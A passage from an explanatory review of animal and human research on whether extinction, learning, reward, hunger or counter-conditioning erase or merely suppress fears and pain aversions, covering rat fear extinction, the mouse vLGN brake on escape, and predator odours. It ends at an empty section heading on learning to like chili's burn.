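Mark Bouton explains these returns by proposing that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first in place. After conditioning, the tone means shock. After extinction, it can also mean no shock, depending on the context. A fear learned in one chamber usually appears at nearly full strength in another, but extinction works best where the animal learned it, so in an unfamiliar place the animal tends to fear the tone again.

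"Context" can include an animal's drug state and the interval between trials, as well as the room. Bouton and colleagues report that rats that went through extinction on a tranquilliser became afraid again when sober. In another case, the learned response returned after a 16-minute gap in rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart, but not in rats whose extinction trials came 16 minutes apart. Changing the interval from 16 minutes to 4 did not bring the response back, and the theory doesn't explain why.

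The best evidence that spontaneous recovery and renewal share a mechanism comes from reminders. In several experiments, a brief visual cue presented between the extinction trials and again just before the test reduced spontaneous recovery, and a similar cue reduced renewal. If the animal had simply lost what it learned in extinction over time, a reminder should have had little effect.

A rival explanation is that Context B itself becomes a safety signal, calming the rat whatever sound is playing. Charles and colleagues tested this by pairing a new sound, a click, with shock in a third chamber. Their rats then froze at the click as much in Context B as in Context A, so Context B was not generally calming. It seemed to signal only that the original tone would not bring a shock there.

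In the inequality $gA>B$, the context sets the gate $g$ for one particular fear, and $A$ itself survives. Bouton's account doesn't specify how much of $A$ survives, so a quantitative model is more helpful for that question.

### Repairing the simple rule

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts erasure when the tone is the only cue, but Paskewitz and colleagues point out that it does not when the chamber also counts as a cue.

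Suppose a tone with a weight of 1 sounds in Context B, which starts at 0. Each tone without a shock lowers both weights by the same amount, and learning stops once they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and Context B at -0.5. The rat is calm, but half of the tone's association with shock is intact. In Context C, where Context B's -0.5 no longer applies, the fear returns at a strength of 0.5.

Reinstatement also follows. In Context B without the tone, the rat expects no shock, so a shock there raises the chamber's weight by 0.3, from -0.5 to -0.2. The next tone in that chamber produces a fear of 0.3. A shock in an unrelated chamber doesn't change Context B's weight, so the fear doesn't return, as in experiments.

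In the model, repeating extinction in new chambers removes more of the original fear. A second chamber lowers the tone's weight from 0.5 to 0.25, and a third lowers it to 0.125. Each move takes away the protection of the previous chamber, so the tone is frightening again, and only fear that the rat expresses can produce the error that weakens it. Extinction in several places does reduce renewal in real rats.

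Explaining spontaneous recovery requires the extra assumption that negative weights fade with time and positive ones don't. Paskewitz and colleagues let negative weights shrink by 0.2% at each time step. After 1,000 steps, the chamber's weight has shrunk from -0.5 to about -0.07, so the tone produces a fear of 0.43. Some independent evidence supports the assumption. In one experiment, a learned safety signal calmed rats less after 35 days than after one day, although the fear it was supposed to calm had not changed.

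The repaired rule still has problems. With one weight per chamber, it makes Context B a general safety signal. Charles and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it, although Paskewitz and colleagues cite another experiment that did. Adding a separate weight for each combination of tone and chamber can avoid this problem. Fast relearning is harder to explain, because the expectation of shock in Context B is zero after extinction, just as it is for a rat that has never heard the tone, and one pairing raises it to 0.6 in both cases.

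The third difficulty concerns the combined effect of a delay and a change of place. If a response recovers over time because a chamber's negative weight fades, a delay should not increase recovery when the test is in a different chamber. Paskewitz and colleagues present this as a new, untested prediction. But Bouton and colleagues had already reported that a delay and a change of place together bring back more of a response than either does alone, which counts against at least the basic version of the model.

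### Where the two memories are

Brain research supports the idea that extinction blocks a learned fear without erasing it. According to Dunsmoor and colleagues' review, the association between tone and shock forms in a brain region called the lateral amygdala. This region excites the neighbouring central nucleus, which produces freezing through its connections to the brainstem and hypothalamus. After extinction, some cells in the lateral amygdala keep responding to the tone even though the animal no longer freezes.

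The infralimbic cortex, a region in the lower middle part of a rat's frontal lobe, provides much of the inhibition of fear after extinction. It probably works by exciting inhibitory cells in or near the amygdala, which then suppress the pathway that produces freezing. Its cells do not respond to the tone during extinction but do respond the next day, and the rats with the largest responses show the least recovery of fear. Stimulating the region reduces freezing even to a tone that has never gone through extinction, so the inhibition itself is not specific to one fear.

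Damage to this area can impair the recall of extinction without impairing the learning of it. Lebron describes rats with lesions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the infralimbic region, that lost their fear normally within a session but did not remember the extinction the next day. Other experimenters found that lesioned rats also needed many more tones to lose their fear, and at least one group found no such effects, so the area's exact role in learning and recall is still uncertain.

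The hippocampus, which helps an animal recognise where it is, seems to select between the memories. If experimenters inactivate it after extinction, a change of place no longer brings the fear back. If they inactivate it before extinction, rats recall the extinction poorly the next day. Reinstatement, in which a fresh shock revives an extinguished fear, also depends on the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, an area with a role in anxiety. *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement* reports that inactivating this area prevents reinstatement but does not stop a change of place from reviving the fear.

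The model that Rajagopal and Polk (2024) built around this circuit in *ConFER* differs from the repaired rule on what remains after extinction. In their model, extinction strengthens only the link between the place and a separate safety memory. The link between tone and shock doesn't weaken, so an animal that returns to Context A shows its full original fear.

### How much of the old fear is left?

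Full recovery would favour *ConFER*, while partial recovery would suggest that extinction also erases something. The evidence is mixed. Bouton and colleagues cite work in which renewed fear was weaker than in animals that had never gone through extinction. In *Ensemble coding of context-dependent fear memory in the amygdala*, the two kinds of rat did not differ significantly in the renewal context, but the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate difference.

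Even if a fear clearly returns only in part after extinction, that doesn't prove the memory was partly erased. Dunsmoor and colleagues note that stronger inhibition of the memory would have the same effect, and Bouton and colleagues suggest that what an animal learns in extinction may partly carry over to new places, which would also weaken the fear there. Changes at the synapses offer more direct evidence. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* reports that extinction produces changes that resemble a reversal of the synaptic strengthening that stored the fear, and concludes that ordinary extinction probably modifies the old memory as well as adding a new one. An animal may therefore lose part of a fear and suppress the rest.

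Researchers have also tried to make the erasure complete by starting extinction before the memory had time to settle. Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006), in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time since fear acquisition*, reported little or no relapse when extinction started between ten minutes and an hour after conditioning. Later work mostly found the opposite. When Binette and colleagues started extinction after 15 minutes, their Wistar rats froze less by the end of the session than rats that had waited a day. But in a test two days after conditioning, their fear was as persistent as in rats that had received no extinction, so delayed extinction worked better despite looking worse in the first session.

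Erasure is more plausible in very young animals. Kim and Richardson reported in 2007 that extinguished fear failed to return in rats a little over two weeks old but did return in rats about a week older. In 2009 Gogolla and colleagues linked this change to perineuronal nets, mesh-like structures that form around some neurons as the brain matures. When they dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult animals, extinction could once again erase fears that the animals learned afterwards. Infant rats forget many things quickly, so their failure to relapse is hard to interpret, but that objection doesn't apply to the adults. If the finding is right, the nets protect fear memories in the mature brain, and whether extinction erases a fear depends partly on the state of the tissue that stores it.

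The most disputed case involves reconsolidation, in which a retrieved memory becomes temporarily unstable and then settles again. In 2009 Monfils and colleagues played rats a single reminder tone, then started extinction while the memory was still unstable. The procedure seemed to prevent relapse. *Learned together, extinguished apart* reports a similar result with a light as the cue. Twelve rats that received a reminder before extinction and ten that received only extinction were equally calm the next day. Twenty-four days after extinction, some fear had returned in the extinction-only rats, while the reminded rats showed no significant return of fear and froze significantly less.

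Schiller and colleagues reported in 2010 that the method works in people, and the finding attracted wide attention because the method needs no drugs or surgery. Others had trouble repeating the result. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes two experiments, one with images that people readily come to fear and one with neutral images. In both, fear returned as strongly as usual to the cue that had received a reminder, and it also returned to the cue that had not. This counts against the explanation that earlier attempts failed because of their choice of images.

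*Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* suggests that results may also be mixed because a reminder doesn't always make the memory unstable. In the paper's experiments, the procedure reduced later recovery of the fear and slowed relearning only when the reminder had made the memory unstable. But this explanation could be used to excuse any failure unless experimenters can check for instability without relying on whether the fear comes back. For now, the procedure may be able to erase a learned fear in rats, but it is unreliable in people.

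The animals had learned all of these fears only days or weeks before extinction taught them an exception. Their inborn aversion to shock stayed intact, which is why reinstatement works. A mouse's fear of an expanding shadow is also inborn, so its brain may not store harmless shadows as exceptions in the same way.

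## Can an inborn fear be unlearned, and where in the brain does the change happen?

Mice can learn to ignore an expanding shadow, at least partly by strengthening the inhibition of their inborn escape circuit. This inhibition comes from below the cortex. The cortex helps strengthen it during learning, but the mice don't need that help once they have learned.

### From the eye to the shelter

The escape circuit is short. According to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, the retina connects directly to the superior colliculus, a visual structure on the roof of the midbrain, and the colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal gray, a deeper midbrain region that starts the escape. Conway and colleagues explain that evidence of a threat builds up in the deep layers of the colliculus until it triggers the upper part of the periaqueductal gray. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons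 in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) adds that excitatory cells there determine both whether a mouse flees and how vigorously.

The circuit doesn't need the forebrain, which includes the cortex. In untrained mice, Mederos and colleagues silenced the higher visual cortex, a group of areas that process signals after the primary visual cortex. The mice fled from the disc as often as before.

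Even so, escape is less automatic than a knee-jerk reflex. Animals often notice a predator well before they run from it, and sometimes they don't run at all. A faint disc triggers escape much less often than a dark one. The circuit therefore behaves as if it had a threshold, which another part of the brain could raise or lower.

### A brake on the colliculus

The ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small area next to the thalamus, is one area that moves this threshold. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, found that about 85% of its cells are inhibitory and that many of them send fibres to the colliculus. They used optogenetics, which involves putting light-sensitive proteins into chosen cells so that light from an optical fibre can switch them on or off. When they activated the inhibitory vLGN cells, the median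 escape rate of eight mice fell from 100% to zero (p = 0.008), and the mice didn't freeze instead. Activating the cells after the disc had appeared still suppressed escape, but it had much less effect once a mouse had turned towards the shelter.

Silencing the same cells had the opposite effect. In ten untrained mice, the median escape rate from faint discs rose from 23% to 52% (p = 0.002). In other tests, mice with a silenced vLGN spent less time in the open centre of an arena, so the vLGN also affects general wariness.

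The strength of this inhibition varied with the mouse's experience. Fratzl and colleagues recorded the activity of vLGN fibres in the colliculus and found that it fell after a mouse saw its first high-contrast disc. The mouse also became more nervous about exploring. After many faint discs had accustomed the mice to the threat, activity returned to about its original level. It was always highest inside the shelter.

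The vLGN suppresses escape mainly from visual threats. Stimulating its fibres in the colliculus cut escapes from a disc of medium contrast from 71% to 30%, but escapes from a loud sound fell only from 52% to 43%, which could easily be chance. Similarly, Lenzi and colleagues had found that mice trained to ignore the disc still ran from a noise. Their trained mice also kept retreating from a live cricket tethered in the arena, with a median of 8.5 retreats in ten minutes compared with 10 for untrained mice. Mice can see crickets, so training had not weakened every fear that depends on vision. Avoidance of unfamiliar prey may use a separate route, from the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray.

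### Why mice learn faster behind a barrier

Mice with free access to a shelter often keep running to it through many presentations and several days of sessions. To speed up learning, Mederos and colleagues adapted a method from Lenzi and colleagues. They used a barrier to keep the mouse at one end of the arena, away from the shelter, and showed it discs of gradually increasing contrast, three at each level. They then removed the barrier and tested the mouse with six to ten discs at full contrast. Most trained mice rarely fled.

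One likely reason for the barrier's effect is that a mouse in a shelter can't find out what would have happened if it had stayed outside. The greedy agent in the shortcut problem has the same difficulty.

An experiment by Lenzi and colleagues suggests a second reason. They showed six mice three full-contrast discs with the shelter open, and the mice fled every time. Barrier training began within 12 minutes. Afterwards these mice still fled on 13 of 18 trials, while ten mice that had gone straight into training fled on only 1 of 30. The first group had seen more harmless discs than the second but had learned much less. When a day passed between the three escapes and the training, mice fled on 4 of 18 trials, so most of the interference had worn off.

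Another eight mice saw only full-contrast discs behind the barrier, and they fled on 1 of 24 trials afterwards, so the high contrast of the first discs doesn't explain the difference. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that fleeing makes the escape pathway more excitable for a while, and that this blocks learning, but they didn't measure the pathway's excitability. If they are right, a mouse with an open shelter renews the block every time it flees.

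In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025) gave 31 mice an open shelter and showed them four to seven sets of discs a day for three days. The mice came to freeze less and spend less time in the shelter afterwards, but they still ran to it just as fast. Over the same days, the response to the disc shrank in the interpeduncular nucleus, another midbrain area. Silencing cells there reduced defensive behaviour, so the vLGN is probably not the only place where learning changes an inborn fear.

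### The cortex teaches the brake

Mederos and colleagues then worked out which brain areas a mouse needs while learning to ignore the disc, and which it needs afterwards. The table lists their main manipulations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the manipulation had no effect.

| Manipulation | When | Mice | Escape from the disc | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
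| Silence higher visual cortex | During learning | 7, and 6 controls | Stayed high | 0.003 |
| Silence higher visual cortex | After learning | 8, and 6 controls | Stayed low | 0.222 |
| Silence its fibres in the vLGN | During learning | 11, and 8 controls | Stayed high | 0.003 |
| Silence its fibres in the colliculus | During learning | 6, and the same 8 controls | Fell as usual | 0.856 |
| Silence fibres from primary visual cortex in the vLGN | During learning | 7, and the same 8 controls | Fell as usual | 0.973 |
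| Silence inhibitory vLGN cells | After learning | 9, with the light on and off | Returned while the light was on | 0.0057 |
| Activate vLGN cells that receive input from higher visual cortex | Without any training | 6, with the light on and off | Fell | 0.004 |
| Destroy those cells | Before learning | 11, and 7 controls | Fell less than usual | 0.039 |
| Destroy vLGN cells that receive input from primary visual cortex | Before learning | 7, and the same 7 controls | Fell as usual | 0.886 |

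The first two rows show that a mouse needs its higher visual cortex to learn that the disc is harmless, but can then use what it has learned without it. A p-value of 0.222 in 14 mice doesn't rule out a small effect, but the contrast with the first row is large. Silencing the same areas with a drug also blocked learning in a slower procedure that left the shelter open, so the result doesn't depend on the barrier.

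If the cortex isn't suppressing the fear after learning, the change must be somewhere else. Silencing the cortex's direct connection to the colliculus did not affect learning. Learning failed only when the team silenced the connection from higher visual cortex to the vLGN.

Silencing the vLGN after learning made the mice flee again at once, and they were calm again as soon as the silencing light went off (p = 0.002). Silencing this area also makes untrained mice more likely to flee, so stronger evidence comes from experiments on only the vLGN cells that receive input from higher visual cortex. Activating those cells made untrained mice behave as if they had already learned. Destroying them before training impaired learning, although the evidence for this is weaker. The amount of damage doesn't explain the impairment, because destroying the more numerous cells connected to the primary visual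 cortex had no effect.

The team also recorded from vLGN cells while mice learned. They counted only activity in the first 300 milliseconds after the disc appeared, long before the average escape began at 1.7 seconds, so that movement wouldn't distort the measurements. Of 520 cells that responded to the disc, 29% began responding more strongly, 13% responded less and the rest didn't change. Most of the cells that the higher visual cortex excites began responding more strongly, and this increase persisted even when the team cut off the cortical input. Mice whose vLGN responses rose sooner also stopped fleeing sooner.

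### How learning strengthens the brake

Before training, the vLGN cells that could stop an escape are inhibited, probably by their neighbours. Learning weakens that inhibition, so the next disc excites these cells more and they inhibit the colliculus more.

The weakening depends on endocannabinoids, signalling molecules that the brain makes and that act on the same receptors as cannabis. Mederos and colleagues propose the following sequence:

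1. The disc excites a vLGN cell through fibres from the retina, while the higher visual cortex excites it too.
2. The combined activity switches on a receptor called mGluR5, and the cell releases endocannabinoids.
3. The endocannabinoids travel backwards across the synapse to the endings of nearby inhibitory fibres, where they bind to CB1 receptors.
4. Those endings then release less GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and the reduction lasts.

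Drugs that block different steps in this sequence all impaired learning. The team infused them into the vLGN before training and compared the treated mice with 13 that received salt water. Mice kept fleeing if they had received a drug that blocked mGluR5 (15 mice, p = 0.001), drugs that stopped endocannabinoid production (6 mice, p = 0.0004) or a drug that blocked CB1 receptors (7 mice, p = 0.0008). The drugs that stopped endocannabinoid production didn't make untrained mice more likely to flee, so they hadn't simply raised the animals' fear. Blocking mGluR5 in the hippocampus, just above the vLGN, had no effect on learning.

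The reverse experiment is perhaps more impressive. The team gave untrained mice a drug that activated CB1 receptors in the vLGN, a small brain area. The mice stopped fleeing from the disc, as trained mice do, and the effect was long-lasting.

To look for the change itself, the team measured spontaneous inhibitory currents in slices of vLGN tissue. In cells with input from the higher visual cortex, these currents were less frequent after learning (p = 0.002) but no smaller (p = 0.827). That pattern usually means the sending cells are releasing less transmitter, as the proposed sequence predicts, while the receiving cells are as sensitive as before. The test treated 59 cells from nine mice as separate observations, so the first p-value is probably too low. But vLGN cells without that cortical input showed no such change.

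### A memory below the cortex

The mouse's learned restraint is stored in the vLGN, and the cortex only has to be active while the mouse learns. Silencing the cortex after training therefore did not release the fear, as it would have if the cortex stored the restraint. In a common picture of instinct, a fixed module below the cortex produces the fear, and a flexible cortex learns when to hold it back. The escape circuit fits that picture fairly well in how it produces the fear, but not in where it stores the restraint.

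In The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, Alexander Heimel, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, calls the location of the change a big surprise. Sonja Hofer, the study's senior author, says in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025) that humans have the pathway too. It is not yet known whether the pathway does the same job in people, and her team plans to study it there.

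The cortex can still influence the vLGN in other situations. Koltchev (2026), in *A hypothalamus-cortex-prethalamic circuit driving courage in aversive environments*, describes two inputs to the vLGN that affect whether a mouse will leave a safe place under threat. Input from the retrosplenial cortex makes the mouse more likely to leave, and input from the hypothalamus makes it more likely to stay. The two inputs mostly reach different vLGN cells, which probably interact. The vLGN therefore seems to combine what a mouse has learned with its current state.

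In the inequality $gA>B$, the vLGN sets the gate $g$, and learning lowers $g$. Escape returns immediately when the vLGN goes silent, which is the main evidence that the inborn aversion, $A$, survives. The escape circuit can still produce a run to the shelter, but parts of it may have changed. Mederos and colleagues think that learning may also alter the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray.

Conway and colleagues trained mice for six days with repeated discs in an arena without a shelter, after which the disc produced much weaker responses in both the deep colliculus and the upper periaqueductal gray. Stronger inhibition from the vLGN would produce this result, but so would weaker connections within the midbrain. Silencing the vLGN in mice trained this way could help distinguish the two explanations, but neither team did this. If the midbrain responses returned to full strength, inhibition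 from the vLGN would account for all of the change. If they returned only in part, learning would also have weakened the midbrain connections.

### Does the fear come back?

A suppressed fear of the disc seems more stable than an extinguished fear of a tone. Lenzi and colleagues tested separate groups of mice at intervals from seven minutes to two weeks after training. The two-week group had only four mice, but none of them fled on any of 12 trials.

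The mice that Conway and colleagues trained stayed calm in a new room and after three weeks, which supports the same conclusion. But the three-week test compared their fear with its level before training, so it rules out a full return of the fear, not a partial one. A shock without the disc didn't revive the fear either. Conway and colleagues take this as evidence against simple habituation, in which a response fades with repetition, because a startling event usually restores a habituated response.

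It isn't clear why this fear should be more stable than a learned one. One possibility is that which of a tone's two meanings the animal recalls depends on the context, whereas the disc itself triggers the stronger vLGN response, which could therefore happen in any room. Nobody has tested this directly. Mederos and colleagues report no tests after long delays or in new rooms, so we don't know whether the vLGN change lasts as long as the calm behaviour. Lenzi and colleagues ran their delayed tests in the arena where the mice had learned. Laboratory mice can live for two years, but none of these experiments followed them for longer than three weeks.

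The mice started freezing again after Conway and colleagues paired the disc with a shock, but this seems to have been a different fear from the original. The researchers had earlier labelled the cells in the ventral hippocampus that were active when the mice first saw the disc. Silencing these cells did not affect the inborn fear. After the pairing, however, silencing them prevented the mice from freezing, and the mice froze again 90 seconds later when the silencing ended.

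So the first frightening encounter had left a memory in the hippocampus that the inborn response didn't depend on, and the shock apparently acted on that memory. The mouse had learned to fear the same object through a different process, though an observer who saw only the freezing could easily conclude that the instinct had come back.

### Fear of a predator's smell

Some other inborn fears fade with repeated exposure, and some don't. *The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews experiments with TMT, a single molecule from fox droppings. Many laboratory rats and mice freeze when they first smell it, although their ancestors had not met a fox for generations. Unlike fear of the disc, this freezing doesn't decline with repeated exposure. The smells of cat droppings and ferret fur also keep their effect, but fear of the smell of cat fur fades. In *Long-lasting FosB/ΔFosB immunoreactivity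 in the rat brain after repeated cat odor exposure*, Staples, McGregor and Hunt gave rats a collar that a cat had worn, for an hour on three occasions, 48 hours apart. The rats retreated from it strongly at first, and their response changed with repetition.

Nobody has a good explanation for why one predator smell loses its effect and another keeps it. TMT might be so unpleasant in itself that no exposure is ever harmless, in which case exposure can't teach the animal that the smell is safe. Rosen and colleagues point out that rats avoid other acrid smells but don't freeze much in response, so unpleasantness alone probably doesn't cause the freezing, though it could help maintain it. They also list habituation and extinction of the TMT response among the topics that need more study, so it is too early to call this fear permanent.

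These fears may also depend on the cortex in a way that flight from the disc doesn't. *Interoceptive Insular Cortex Mediates Both Innate Fear and Contextual Threat Conditioning* reports that rats need part of the insular cortex, a region that monitors the state of the body, to freeze at the smell of a cat, an unlearned response. An inborn fear can therefore involve the cortex from the start, and a brake in the vLGN is unlikely to control such a fear because it acts mainly on visual responses in the colliculus.

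An animal can also act against an inborn dislike without losing any of it. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) let thirsty mice look for water at two ports, one with an attractive smell and one with an aversive smell. The mice preferred the attractive port until the researchers made water less likely there, then came to prefer the aversive one. This change required the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps animals compare the values of their options. The desire for water seems more likely to have outweighed the dislike than suppressed it, and the smell may have been as unpleasant as ever. If so, the mice should go back to the attractive port as soon as both ports are equally likely to give water.

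## How do people and animals override pain, and does the aversion remain?

People and animals that override pain usually keep their aversion to it. They still flinch or sweat, and they avoid the source of the pain again once they have no reason to put up with it. Hunger, however, can suppress one kind of pain for as long as the animal needs food. People who learn to like chili even seem to enjoy the burn itself.

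### Pain for money, shocks for shells

The simplest way to get someone to accept pain is to pay them. *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice* (Talmi, Dayan and colleagues, 2009) analysed the choices of 18 volunteers who could win money along with an electric shock to the hand. Each volunteer set the shock at the strongest level they could tolerate without distress. On every trial they chose between two faces, one of which produced an outcome 75% of the time and the other 25%. The outcome was the sum of money shown on the screen, a gain or loss of up to 57 pence, together with either the shock or a barely noticeable touch. On shock trials, volunteers therefore had to accept a higher risk of pain to get the better chance of winning money.

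Volunteers usually chose the money despite the prospect of pain. That prospect made them less likely to pick the 75% face only when the gain was in the lower half of the range. When the gain was in the upper half, they picked that face about as often as when the stimulus was a touch.

Talmi and colleagues wanted to know whether people simply subtract the pain from the money. If $m$ is the money and $c$ is what it would take to compensate for the pain, simple subtraction makes an outcome worth $m-c$. In the alternative model, pain also dulls the appeal of the money, so the outcome is worth

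$$m-c-km$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1. The volunteer then breaks even at $m=c/(1-k)$. If the pain costs 10 pence and $k$ is 0.25, the break-even offer rises from 10 pence to about 13, and each extra penny counts for only three quarters of a penny.

The second model, which included dulling, fitted slightly better than subtraction. On a score that penalises extra terms, where lower is better, it scored 3,841, compared with 3,851 for subtraction and 4,128 for a model with money alone. Eleven of the 18 volunteers became less sensitive to money under threat of pain, while the other seven only demanded more of it. Brain scans showed a matching effect in the ventral striatum and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity followed the expected money less closely on pain trials. In the inequality $gA>B$, the prospect of pain can therefore lower $B$ as well as contributing to $A$. The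 review *Pain, decisions, and actions* also concludes that people take expected pain into account when they evaluate a reward.

The payments seem to have outweighed the aversion without suppressing it. Shocks made the volunteers sweat more than touches did, regardless of the payment, and they sweated most when a shock came with a gain. Sweating measures arousal rather than unpleasantness, so this isn't conclusive. But the volunteers also came to like the faces paired with pain less than the faces paired with touch.

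Hermit crabs make a similar trade-off. They live in empty snail shells and rarely abandon one unless they have another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews an experiment in which he and Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage every two seconds until most of them got out. Crabs in a preferred kind of shell stayed until 17.7 volts on average, compared with 15.0 volts for crabs in a less preferred kind. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* adds that the kind of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched. The better shell made crabs willing to bear about 2.7 volts more, apparently without making them less sensitive to the shock.

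In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) used weaker shocks, and most of the crabs stayed in their shells. When then offered a new shell, these crabs were more likely to move in than crabs that had not been shocked, and they approached it faster and inspected it less. Another study found similar changes a day later. The shocks still mattered to the crabs that stayed, since they took the next chance to leave.

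A later experiment is harder to explain as crabs simply weighing the shock against the danger of leaving their shells. Only 41% of crabs left when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when it had no added smell. If the crabs had been weighing the two, those that left despite the predator smell should have tolerated a higher voltage first, but they left at about the same voltage as crabs in the other groups. The smell may have kept some crabs from leaving at any voltage and had no effect on the rest. However, the shocks stopped at 25 volts, so the average excluded any crabs that would have left only at a higher voltage, and this could have hidden a difference.

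Elwood argues that these trade-offs rule out a mere reflex and are consistent with pain, though they don't prove that crabs feel it. The evidence for an aversion is stronger, because an aversion requires only a disposition to avoid the shock.

### How a decision can turn pain down

Choosing to accept pain may also make it hurt less. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* reports that a painful stimulus felt less intense when people accepted a monetary reward that came with it, and more intense when they turned down the reward to avoid it. Both effects were stronger in people who cared more about the money than the pain.

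The neuroscientist Howard Fields had proposed a theory, the motivation-decision model, that predicts this pattern. According to Fields, the brain has to decide whether to respond to pain or pursue something else, such as food or safety from a predator. If the other goal matters more, the brain reduces the pain so that it interferes less, but it can also increase the pain if responding to it matters more.

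The brain can override pain through descending control, a set of pathways from the brain to the spinal cord. The best known starts in the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that also triggers a mouse's escape from an expanding disc. It continues through the rostral ventromedial medulla, near the bottom of the brainstem, and ends where pain signals from the body enter the spinal cord. Some cells in the medulla weaken those signals and others strengthen them, so this pathway can alter a pain signal before it reaches most of the brain.

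If Fields is right, outweighing can lead to suppression. Suppose an aversion has a strength $A$ of 10 and a gate $g$ of 0.8, so it counts for 8 in the decision. A prize of 9 outweighs it. If accepting the pain then lowers $g$ to 0.5, the aversion counts for 5, and the animal will carry on even if the prize shrinks to 7. An animal first offered a prize of 7 for the same pain would have refused. If refusing then raised $g$ to 1, the aversion would count for 10, and a prize of 9 would no longer be enough. The two animals have the same underlying aversion but behave differently because of their earlier decisions.

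Talmi's experiment is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. Volunteers sweated more in response to a shock that came with a gain than to one that came without, although accepting pain for money should have reduced the pain. They didn't rate the intensity of each shock, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

### Hunger and lasting pain

Hunger suppresses pain more clearly than money does. Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain* describes a 2018 study in which Alhadeff, Betley and colleagues tested mice that had not eaten for 24 hours. The mice responded normally to acute pain, the immediate kind that makes an animal pull away from something hot. But they responded much less to inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows an injury, and behaved similarly to mice given an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

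The researchers also exposed mice to inflammatory pain in a particular place. Well-fed mice later avoided that place, but hungry mice did not. This suggests that hunger had suppressed the unpleasantness of the pain as well as the behaviour that usually goes with it. If hunger had only outweighed the pain, the hungry mice should still have learned to dislike the place.

The suppression starts with AgRP neurons, cells that become active when an animal needs food. When the team switched these cells on artificially, responses to inflammatory pain subsided but responses to acute pain stayed intact. They then activated the cells in groups, based on where in the brain their fibres go. Only one group, a few hundred cells that connect to the parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem, strongly affected pain. These cells release the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y, and when the team blocked its receptors,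 the pain returned.

That return is the best evidence that hunger leaves the source of the pain intact. Similarly, when Mederos and colleagues silenced the vLGN in trained mice, the mice promptly ran from the disc again. But a mouse has to learn that the disc is harmless, whereas hunger seems to suppress lasting pain without any training. The suppression ends once the animal has eaten.

The parabrachial nucleus is a good place for such a gate. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes it as a main gateway through which danger signals reach higher parts of the brain. Silencing its connections to the central amygdala relieves the extra sensitivity that follows an injury but doesn't change ordinary sensitivity to pain. Lasting and acute pain therefore depend on partly different cells, which may be how hunger can suppress lasting pain and spare acute pain. The parabrachial nucleus can also trigger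 escape from a painful stimulus through the lower brainstem, without involving higher areas.

Goldstein and colleagues identified the cells that neuropeptide Y acts on (*A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain*, 2025). These cells became more active after an injury, and their activity predicted how the animals coped with it. Thirst and signs of a predator suppressed lasting pain in the same way as hunger, whatever the type of injury. Penn Today reports that the cells fired steadily during lasting pain rather than in a brief burst. They were scattered among many other cell types, not grouped in a distinct cluster as the team had expected. Betley thinks this arrangement may let the brain dampen several kinds of painful input at once.

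Hunger may have a slightly broader effect in people. Wright, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, gave 14 volunteers painful laser pulses in two sessions, one after an overnight fast and one after a large breakfast. The volunteers initially rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but the difference was temporary. Laser pulses cause acute pain, which hunger did not reduce in mice. People's ratings might reflect a change in how pain feels that doesn't show in a mouse's reactions, but a study of 14 people is too small to settle this.

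### When a shock means food

An animal can also learn that a painful stimulus predicts something good. In 1912 Erofeeva, a student of Ivan Pavlov, applied a mild electric shock to one part of a dog's skin and then fed the dog. With repetition, the dog's inborn defensive reactions disappeared and it began to salivate at the shock. This procedure is called counter-conditioning.

Outweighing doesn't explain this very well, because a dog that was only putting up with the shock to get food should still have struggled or pulled away. Pavlov later wrote that the pulse and breathing of such dogs hardly changed either, so the training had altered more than their visible behaviour.

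However, when the experimenter shocked other parts of the body, the dog almost stopped salivating and became very agitated. The inborn aversion to shock was still there, and the dog had learned an exception for one patch of skin. Similarly, a rat whose fear of a tone has been extinguished in one chamber fears the tone again in another.

It isn't clear what happened to the aversion at the trained patch. The dog might have been suppressing it, or the shock there might have stopped being unpleasant. An experimenter could test this by continuing the shocks without food until the dog stopped salivating. If the dog then struggled, the food signal had probably been suppressing an intact aversion. If it stood calmly, it seems the aversion at that spot had gone, at least for a while.

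Joseph Wolpe later used the same principle to treat learned fears. In experiments published in 1952, he gave cats shocks in a cage after a sound, until they refused to eat there even when hungry. He then fed them in places more and more like the cage, and eventually they ate in the cage itself. Feeding had removed their fear of the places where they ate, but the sound could still frighten them, and that fear had to be treated separately. Wolpe's method became systematic desensitization, in which a patient practises relaxing while facing gradually more frightening things.

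### Learning to like the burn

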